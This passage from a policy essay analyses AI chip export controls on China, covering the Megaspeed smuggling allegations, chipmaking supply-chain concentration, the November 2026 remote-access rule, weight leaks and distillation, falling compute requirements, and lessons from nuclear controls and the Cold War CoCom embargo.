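The original accusation came from a New York Times investigation, which reported that Megaspeed had bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia's processors and had allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China (summarised in Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. At the price per chip in the Russian case, $2 billion would buy more than 50,000 chips, so Megaspeed alone could have had enough for the training run calculated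 above.

The official record contains much less detail. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. When the two departments published this account on 17 November 2026, they announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not say how many chips the agents had found.

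Other points are in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays another New York Times report, that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. In their statement, the departments complain of inaccurate reporting but do not address that claim directly. Alice Huang's position is also unclear. Press reports say that she stopped being managing director in late 2023, but American officials describe her as chief executive in June 2025. According to Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair*, Singapore found that she had understated her role but did not find enough evidence that she had committed an offence. Singapore is still investigating the company.

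It matters which half of the original accusation is true. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, it broke American export rules, and a register with regular location checks might have revealed this within weeks. If it kept the chips in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, American rules at the time generally did not forbid that, and every location check would have shown the chips where they were supposed to be.

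## Whether buyers can make or rent what they cannot buy

A Chinese developer that cannot import American AI chips can buy Chinese ones or rent American ones in another country. Renting takes only a contract and an internet connection. To make its own chips, China has to reproduce a supply chain in which most steps can be done by very few firms.

### How few firms can make an AI chip

Engineers design the chip with specialised software. A factory called a foundry then builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer, using a lithography machine to print each layer's pattern with light. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working.

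| Step | Firms able to do it at the frontier | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and a few others | At least 4 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 3 |
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML | 1 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE, Amkor | About 5 |

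Sastry and colleagues cite 6 to 59 makers for each item on the nuclear dual-use list. Among the steps in chipmaking, only design might have that many. TSMC does most of the world's advanced fabrication and packaging, so counting the makers at each step understates how concentrated chipmaking is.

These firms are based in only a few countries. Britain needed help from at least five other governments when it tried to keep inverters from Pakistan in 1978. The United States needed only the Dutch government's help to keep the best lithography machines from China, and that government has never let ASML ship one there.

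The numbers are this low only at the frontier. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both make an older type of lithography machine, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. A foundry can make fairly advanced chips with the older machines, but this takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. Denying China the newest machines therefore limits the quality and number of chips it can make but does not stop production.

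### From chips back to the machines that make them

A country that cannot buy chips can build a foundry, so the controls also cover foundry equipment, as nuclear controls cover machine tools. But only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it sells just a few dozen a year, to a handful of chipmakers, for well over $100 million each. Officials can therefore examine every sale individually, which would be impossible for machine tools such as lathes.

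The machines also need spare parts and regular visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so governments can still put pressure on a factory after it has bought them. Older lithography machines are more like machine tools, because factories use them to make chips for cars and household appliances, and restricting all of them would disrupt many ordinary industries.

The United States has extended its controls to earlier steps in the supply chain in stages. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the October 2022 rule already covered AI chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies could have supplied substitutes for some of the American equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023.

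In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. The same rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended the controls to more foreign-made equipment, on the grounds that it relies on American technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception that lets companies make limited sales to less advanced factories under strict conditions. American firms can therefore keep selling equipment for older chips, which makes up most of the harmless trade.

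Controls on design software have been less steady. In August 2022 the United States began to require licences for software used to design the newest kind of transistor. In May 2025 it told the three main suppliers that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. Software is also harder to withhold than a machine, because a customer who already has a copy may be able to keep using it, though without support or the updates needed for newer manufacturing processes.

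### What China makes for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest foundry company, now manufactures them. Huawei's 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second by outside estimates, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of 54,000, more than four times the 910C's, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

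The gap between Chinese and American chips may widen before it narrows. In September 2025 Huawei said that its next chip, the 950, would do a thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second. That would give it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, lower than the 910C's. Huawei plans to compensate with faster links between chips and much larger clusters. This uses more electricity, but China has plenty of it.

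Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make differ a good deal. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) across its whole range. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies would yield fewer than 1.6 million finished chips.

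A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep Huawei from reaching its target of 600,000 910C chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the main Chinese company trying to make this memory, would produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei could still reach its target if it had enough foreign memory left from before the December 2024 rule. The target and the memory estimate are both forecasts, and Huawei does not publish its output.

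The people who make these comparisons often have a position on the controls. McGuire, who supports them, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell to China, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". Both could be partly right, because McGuire was estimating total output while Huang was describing ability. Total output matters more to a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips.

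China has also made progress on lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of machine only ASML sells. It could generate the necessary light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips. China may be faster because it knows that the machine can be built and has hired former ASML engineers. But Iran's experience suggests that getting from a first working machine to production can still be slow. It had a centrifuge running by 1997 and still had no finished plant six years later.

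A late success would also be worth less to China than to a country building centrifuges, because a Chinese-made chip with a 2022 design would have to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling by then.

### Whether the controls sped China up

Castro argues that the controls strengthened Huawei by driving Chinese customers to it. His critics reply that China was building a chip industry anyway, and the dates partly support them. Huawei announced the first of its large Ascend chips, the family that includes the 910C, in October 2018, seven months before the United States restricted sales to the company and four years before the chip rules. By July 2022, analysts had found that SMIC was making chips only a generation or two behind the best.

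The controls seem to have had more effect on where Huawei's chips were made. TSMC made the early ones in Taiwan until American rules cut Huawei off in 2020, and Huawei then turned to SMIC. Huawei would have had little commercial reason to switch while it could still order from TSMC, the better manufacturer. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies had since got "millions of chips" made illicitly at TSMC, which suggests that they still preferred it. It also means that some chips counted as Chinese output came from Taiwan.

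Even if the controls increased Chinese production, China may have lost more computing power than it gained. The 600,000 910Cs that Huawei planned to make would have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 470,000 H100s. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for the same year, and an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. If the United States had refused all those orders, China would have lost about four times the computing power that Huawei planned to supply. Only part of Huawei's supply would count as a gain from the controls, because Huawei would have made some of those chips without them.

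This comparison covers a single year. Castro worries that Huawei will use the protected market to pay for better chips later, and his argument would be stronger if SMIC and CXMT expanded quickly. But they need chipmaking machines to expand, and the controls on those machines are intended to deny them the best ones. The machine controls therefore help contain a competitor that the chip controls encourage. A government that kept the chip controls but allowed the machines to be sold would still encourage that competitor but do less to contain it.

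### Using chips in another country

Renting AI hardware has no close counterpart among precursors, and only a loose one in the nuclear industry. A power company can send natural uranium to an enrichment company, pay to have it enriched and get back material for reactor fuel. But the enrichment company decides how far to enrich the uranium, and the product must be shipped back under safeguards. By contrast, a data-centre owner may not know what a customer is calculating, and the customer can download the finished model.

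For years American rules seemed to allow Chinese companies to use advanced chips remotely in third countries. A rule of October 2023 barred companies from sending such chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review, the rule did not expressly cover chips that stayed in the third country while a Chinese company used them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also given general advice that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

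Data centres then multiplied in South-East Asia. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington research group, told the Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. That figure is limited evidence of where the chips went, because Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025 assigned sales to the country it billed. Nvidia said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its sales.

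ChinaTalk has made the most detailed public estimates of how much AI compute China rents. In mid-November 2026 it said that rented chips abroad supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. Later that month, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate to about one-fifth. Rented chips made up a larger share, about one-third, of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they are in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk put this rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100s.

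The estimate fell by half within weeks, which shows how uncertain these numbers are. Even so, 1.2 million H100s would be hard to replace with Chinese chips. If Huawei made 600,000 910Cs a year, matching the rented compute would take about two and a half years of its output, or about six years if memory limited production to 250,000 a year.

The ChinaTalk article estimates that cutting off this supply would add about six months to the American lead. The delay formula given earlier produces a similar figure. A developer that loses a third of its compute needs 1.5 times what it has left to make up the loss. If the compute required for a given capability halves every year, the delay is log<sub>2</sub>(1.5), or 0.58 years, which is about seven months. The delay would be shorter if China's remaining supply grew.

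The best-known case concerns Moonshot, a Chinese developer. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, The Straits Times). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, according to Stan (2026, *White House*). By November, Fedasiuk was saying, without the qualifier "likely", that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on the Thai servers.

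Kratsios published no evidence with his accusation, but the broader claim that Chinese developers use advanced American chips has some independent support. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in six leading models from four Chinese developers. According to ChinaTalk, the developers could only have rented or smuggled such chips. The analysis cannot show which they did, and until November 2026 that could determine whether they had broken American rules.

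### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that they know will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume of computing power". The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

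The limit of 12 million TPP equals 758 H100s or 223 B300s, by National Law Review's calculation. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among connected sites, because the rule combines the totals of data centres that work as a single pool.

A cluster just under the limit is much too small to train a leading model, but it could still run perhaps twenty copies of one, at a few dozen chips per copy. The rule therefore restricts training more than use, although a Chinese company serving millions of customers from abroad would also need a licence.

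An exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which BIS says do not pose the same threat. These systems may run on the same chips as other AI systems, so the exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips. Holland & Knight notes that companies must file a report to use the exemption, and that the computing must be exclusively for recommendations. The exemption resembles a declared end use for methylamine, except that a data centre can change what it is doing within hours.

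If a data centre starts to exceed the limit after it receives the chips, BIS requires its owner or operator to apply for a licence. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and will decide each one individually, but has not published the factors it will consider.

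A chip company is expected to find out who its customers' customers are by obtaining the data centre's own checks on its users, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Taminco, by contrast, collected names from its agent and asked nothing further. The new rule makes it harder for sellers to plead ignorance, but a company that wants to make the sale still does the first check.

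The rule requires a licence for chips going to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, which supports the limit on renting. Fedasiuk says Washington chose countries where it knew companies were passing chips on or renting them out on a large scale. Brazil has looser rules on disclosing who runs a business, and McGuire points to large data centres being built there for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

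Chinese developers may look elsewhere for chips to rent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* says Moonshot was apparently trying to rent chips in Europe. Most European buyers do not need a licence just because of where they are, but the limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies to their data centres.

### Chips that foundries make for other designers

A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it. In January 2025 the United States tried to close this route with a BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, relying on approved designers, approved packaging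 companies or "authorized" designers who meet set criteria. In April 2026 BIS postponed a deadline in the rule, and McGuire says the requirement had not really been in force.

The November rule leaves designers in China and some other countries with fewer ways to avoid the presumption. McGuire says any Chinese company will now need a licence for a chip made with a process of 14 nanometres or finer, subject to some technical limits. Xiaomi, for example, would have to apply before TSMC could make its phone processors. The requirement therefore covers many more harmless products.

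The restrictions also affect some friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel cannot become "authorized", so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. Foundries can at least check a designer's name and headquarters before production begins, and there are far fewer advanced foundries than data centres.

### Doubts about the government's authority

BIS says that part of the new policy has been law since 2023. By its interpretation, chips were already "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Megaspeed could therefore have been breaking the rules even if all its chips stayed in South-East Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has begun to require its partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers.

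Lawyers are unconvinced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deals "significant but contestable". WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed the bill, but it had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months when the rule appeared.

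BIS's authority is more certain over shipments of new chips, because it has long controlled exports of physical goods. It is less certain over a foreign company that already owns the chips and only wants to change who uses them. If a court rejected that part of the rule, BIS could still block the company's next shipment. That threat would deter a data centre that needs new chips every few years much more than a company willing to keep using the chips it has.

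The largest gap is in the United States, where the new limit does not apply because a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported. A Chinese company can rent as many of these chips as the owner will provide. McGuire expects Chinese developers to move their work from Johor in Malaysia to Northern Virginia unless the Commerce Department acts, which he thinks it already has the power to do. ChinaTalk expects the department to clarify the point. A limit would be easier to enforce in Virginia than in Johor, since American officials could inspect the data centre without another government's permission.

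## Whether controlling chips still matters once models can be copied

A developer that rents chips depends on the data centre only while using them. When training ends, it can download the model's weights and run the model elsewhere on far fewer chips. Anyone it gives the weights to can do the same.

### Why a model is harder to contain than uranium

A country with enough enriched uranium for one bomb has to do another 5,400 SWU of enrichment to get enough for a second. But a developer who has spent 10<sup>26</sup> operations training a model can make a second copy for little more than the cost of storing it. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fit in a one-terabyte file, which a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in a little over two hours.

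Running the copy also takes much less hardware than training the original. The training run calculated earlier used 32,000 chips for 90 days, while running one copy of a leading model takes perhaps a few dozen, about a thousandth as many.

Bomb designs are as easy to copy as model weights, and much of the physics has been public for decades. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret work to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. This knowledge has not given everyone a bomb because each bomb still requires uranium or plutonium, so controls on those materials apply to every bomb built. A weights file, unlike a bomb design, is the finished product and needs only chips to run it, so controls on training chips apply only to the first copy of a model.

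### How models spread

Much of the copying is lawful, because some developers publish their weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Such releases greatly weaken chip controls as a way to deny someone a particular capability. A buyer with an eighth of the chips needed for a 90-day training run would take about two years to train the model, but might be able to download an equally good one after about four months.

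The wait may be longer for the models that worry governments most. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten predicted that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in another six to twelve months. The American government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Neither precaution works for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

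Developers may stop releasing open-weight models as training becomes more expensive. Alexander estimates that the latest ones cost more than $100 million each to train, and doubts that companies would still publish the weights of a model that cost $10 billion. He also notes that most open-weight models are Chinese. Chip controls on China therefore slow the development of some of the models that people elsewhere download, and may partly explain the lag that Epoch measured.

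Much less is known about theft. The best-documented cases are leaks of files that a developer had already shared with outsiders. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. A government that stole a more advanced model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

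A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July the White House accused Moonshot of stealing Anthropic's AI but published no evidence.

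Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, and its figures do not show how much the other models improved. Distillation still takes chips to train and run the new model, but it lets a developer benefit from someone else's expensive training run without obtaining the chips that run required or the model file. Precursor controls face a weaker version of this problem, because a chemist can work out from a sample how a drug was made but still has to get the ingredients.

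### The control on weights that the United States repealed

The United States wrote an export control for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on certain American-controlled chips.

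The BIS rule exempted published weights, and any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful published one. Each open-weight release trained with more compute than any before it would therefore have reduced the range of closed models the rule could cover. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the conditions for control, but it expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

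Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. The November 2026 rule on rented computing finally removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight.

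In its summary of the November rule, BIS says only that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that the repeal formalises the 2025 announcement. In that announcement, the Commerce Department said the AI Diffusion Rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster notes that American companies and allies had been protesting. These objections apply to that rule as a whole, which also restricted chip exports worldwide, and do not explain why the control on weights had to be repealed.

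The repeal probably did little to make copying easier, because the control did not apply to published weights and thieves would have ignored it. It would mainly have affected companies that wanted to put their best closed model in a foreign data centre or give its weights to a foreign customer. Still, nuclear suppliers require safeguards on enriched uranium as well as on centrifuges, while the United States now has a specific control on AI chips but none on the weights of models trained with them.

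One indirect restriction remains. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions in January for selling certain chips to China. According to Alexander, chipmakers must certify that their customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the American government. As he describes it, customers don't need the government's permission. BIS would also have trouble punishing a Chinese company that broke its promise, except by refusing it more chips.

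### How the compute requirement shrinks

Physics fixes the separative work needed for a given amount of bomb material, as long as the feed and tails stay the same. A better centrifuge does this work faster but does not reduce the total. In AI, by contrast, better training methods and data let a later developer reach the same capability with fewer computing operations.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

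The table applies gains of three and six times a year to the training run that would take 7,900 chip-years today. Three is close to Epoch's central estimate. The table also includes six, which is just above Epoch's range, in case progress has sped up since 2023.

| Years from now | Centrifuge-years for one bomb | Chip-years at 3 times a year | Chip-years at 6 times a year | Chips for a 90-day run |
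|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 7,900 | 7,900 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 2,630 | 1,320 | 10,700 or 5,300 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 880 | 220 | 3,600 or 890 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 290 | 37 | 1,200 or 150 |

The uncertainty grows each year. After three years, Epoch's interval runs from 54 to 1,330 chip-years. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is an imperfect guide to how useful or dangerous they are. But even at the slowest rate in the interval, the requirement falls by more than 80% in three years.

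Chips also get cheaper. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so 32,000 of them would cost about $1.3 billion. He says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. With methods also improving threefold each year, the chips for an equally capable model would cost about $16 million after three years. Kemp thought a basic centrifuge plant might cost about $20 million, but it took decades before so many countries could build centrifuges.

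### What this does to a fixed threshold

A developer renting as much as the November rule allows, which equals 758 H100s, would need more than ten years for the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer who starts two years from now could reach the same capability in about 14 months, and one who starts three years from now could reach it in under five months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the developer who waits three years would need about two and a half weeks.

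BIS could lower the limit to keep pace. After three years at the threefold rate, the limit would have to fall to 28 H100s, which fit in four servers. At the sixfold rate, it would have to fall to three or four chips. Licensing officers would then have to examine small businesses and university departments, much as a nuclear control on every lathe would cover most engineering firms.

The same fixed threshold can also become too low. If the largest training runs keep growing, more models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some well behind the best. A government that only wants to watch the leading developers should therefore raise the threshold over time, while one that wants to keep today's most dangerous capabilities from spreading has to lower it. A government with both aims would need to test what models can do, because counting operations cannot serve both for long.

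### Training on scattered or weaker chips

Someone who cannot build a large data centre might try to train a model on many smaller groups of chips in different places. In ordinary training the chips exchange data constantly, so slow connections leave them idle. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, avoids much of this delay by having each group train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. In an experiment with a small language model, eight groups did as well as one fully connected system while communicating 500 times less.

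Alexander reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it still used AI chips. A chip registry or a limit on chip sales would therefore still apply to such a project, though an inspector looking for one enormous building might miss it.

Ordinary devices are much less suitable, because they have little memory and slow connections. Plan A, the proposal Alexander defends, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He concludes that even the Chinese government could not do this secretly.

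This is reassuring about the frontier as it advances, but less so about capabilities that are at the frontier today. With threefold yearly gains, the same model would need only about 0.6% to 1.1% of those devices after two years. Even if decentralised runs stayed at 0.1% of today's frontier scale, they could match today's best models in a little over six years, or in under four at the sixfold rate.

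Plan A allows for growth in consumer hardware. If production seemed likely to reach twice its current level, governments could cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. But another part of the plan could make the problem worse. It would require developers to publish the research behind their models, to stop a few companies from gaining too much power, and this would help anyone with a hidden stock of chips as well as legitimate competitors.

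### What chips still decide

Better methods help the developers with the most chips too, so chip controls can still affect who gets a new capability first.

A Rhodium Group scenario suggests how much enforcement could matter. With strict controls on smuggling, renting and chip sales, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, rather than six times as much. Under the delay formula, doubling this ratio adds one halving time to the American lead, or about eight months on Epoch's central estimate. The gain would be smaller if China's supply kept growing. The estimate is also rough because the formula treats each country's compute as if it all went into one model.

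By 2030 the gap in the same scenario would be 17 times if China's chip production grew slowly and five times if it grew quickly. That difference amounts to about 14 months, so over the longer period China's chip production may matter more than the rules on renting. If the United States instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, Rhodium expects the gap to fall from seven times in 2027 to three to five times in 2030.

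Chips also limit how many copies of a model someone can run. If each copy takes 30 chips, running 10,000 copies takes 300,000, about a quarter of the number ChinaTalk estimates China rents abroad. Someone who stole the weights would still need chips on that scale to use the model across a large economy. This limit also weakens as models of a given ability need fewer chips to run. Alexander estimates that the price of AI output falls about 40-fold each year, though price is not an exact measure of the chips required.

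The number of copies would matter most if AI systems took over much of AI research. Rhodium describes a range of possibilities, from models that help write code, which developers already use, to models that build their successors without human help, which is not yet possible. If many copies can work on different experiments at once, a developer with more chips can run more copies and more experiments, and so make faster progress. A rival that stole the weights would have the same models but would still need chips to run the copies and their experiments.

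Rhodium reports that Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a limited time to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and others expect AI to develop more gradually, with tighter controls mainly encouraging China to make its own chips. The value of a few months' lead depends largely on which view is right. An eight-month lead could be decisive if automated research gives the first developer a lasting advantage, but if progress is gradual, rivals can catch up using published models and better methods.

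Governments can also use the time to prepare. If a closed model can find weaknesses in software, its developer can let defenders use it to repair them before an open-weight model can find them too. Four months is enough to fix many programs, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or build up stocks of vaccines. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and its allies also argue that the United States can safely slow its own most dangerous work only if China slows down too.

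A terrorist group could run a single copy of a model on a few dozen chips, far too few to fall under a limit on large data centres. Chip controls can still affect such a group indirectly, by delaying the developer whose model it would download. Once the weights are public, governments can only defend against what the model makes possible.

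## Whether governments and companies will keep to the controls

A lead in computing power lasts only as long as suppliers keep withholding chips, which they may have to do for years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has kept up its controls for half a century, even through the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its original members. By contrast, the United States tightened its rules on selling AI chips to China in April 2025, loosened them that summer and again in December, and tightened them in November 2026.

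### What the nuclear suppliers agreed about

India's 1974 nuclear test brought the suppliers together because it worried all of them. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. The Soviet Union pressed for stricter inspections than France would accept. A buyer that one superpower refused could therefore rarely rely on the other to supply it.

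In return for the buyers agreeing not to build nuclear weapons, Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Most governments wanted power stations rather than bombs, so they gave up little. The suppliers also lost little, since they could still sell reactors and fuel to anyone who admitted inspectors.

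One objection to nuclear controls is that they favour countries that already have the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. Belfield cites the complaint that it divides the world unfairly into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also made exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from the rule requiring inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activity. Almost every country has stayed in the treaty anyway, which suggests that most still think membership worthwhile.

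### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

CoCom, which ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, offered the bloc nothing in return. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom's record that such embargoes grow, leak, and divide the allies who run them.

CoCom's restrictions grew because almost any advanced industry can help an army. In 1976 an American report argued for controlling manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, which brought more civilian technology under the restrictions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians were angry to learn that some of the invaders' trucks came from a factory with Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The chip rules have grown too, adding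 24 types of chipmaking equipment in December 2024 alone. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the list short was a daily battle.

The Soviet Union also obtained Western technology despite the embargo. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had acquired. CoCom's members also weakened the embargo by requesting thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

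Even that reduced lead was long by AI standards, but the embargo may explain little of it. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to make good use of stolen technology. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try new methods. In one case they made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify how many times to turn the valve and with which hands.

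Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology than Soviet ones were. SMIC made advanced chips with older lithography machines, and China now supplies 80% of the world's solar cell exports. If the Soviet economy's own weaknesses caused most of the technological lag that people credit to CoCom, a similar embargo on China should achieve less.

One CoCom member's lapse can lead to another's. The Japanese company Toshiba had refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. France justified its sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba and a Norwegian firm then supplied machines that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

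The Cold War allies in CoCom had less to lose from restricting trade than today's suppliers do. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom members also shared a clearer enemy. The Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Europe, but the Dutch, who control the best lithography machines, face no direct military threat from China.

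### A target that makes chips itself

Like nuclear controls, chip controls have the advantage that very few countries make the goods. In most other respects they resemble CoCom. The Soviet Union helped write the nuclear suppliers' rules, while China is the main target of the chip rules and has its own chip industry. China could eventually supply countries to which the United States refuses to sell chips. The US government seems to have this in mind, since in May 2025 it called for worldwide restrictions on the use of Huawei's chips.

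The comparison would change if the controls were aimed at terrorists. China has as much reason as the United States to keep dangerous AI from them, just as the Soviet Union had reason to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. But China is unlikely to help enforce rules that also restrict China.

The chip controls also lack a body like CoCom, whose decisions applied to every member at once. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members but lets each approve any sale. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to its control lists. The United States has therefore negotiated with governments separately, which takes time. Chinese companies used the gap between the American announcement and the allies' own rules to stockpile chips and older lithography machines.

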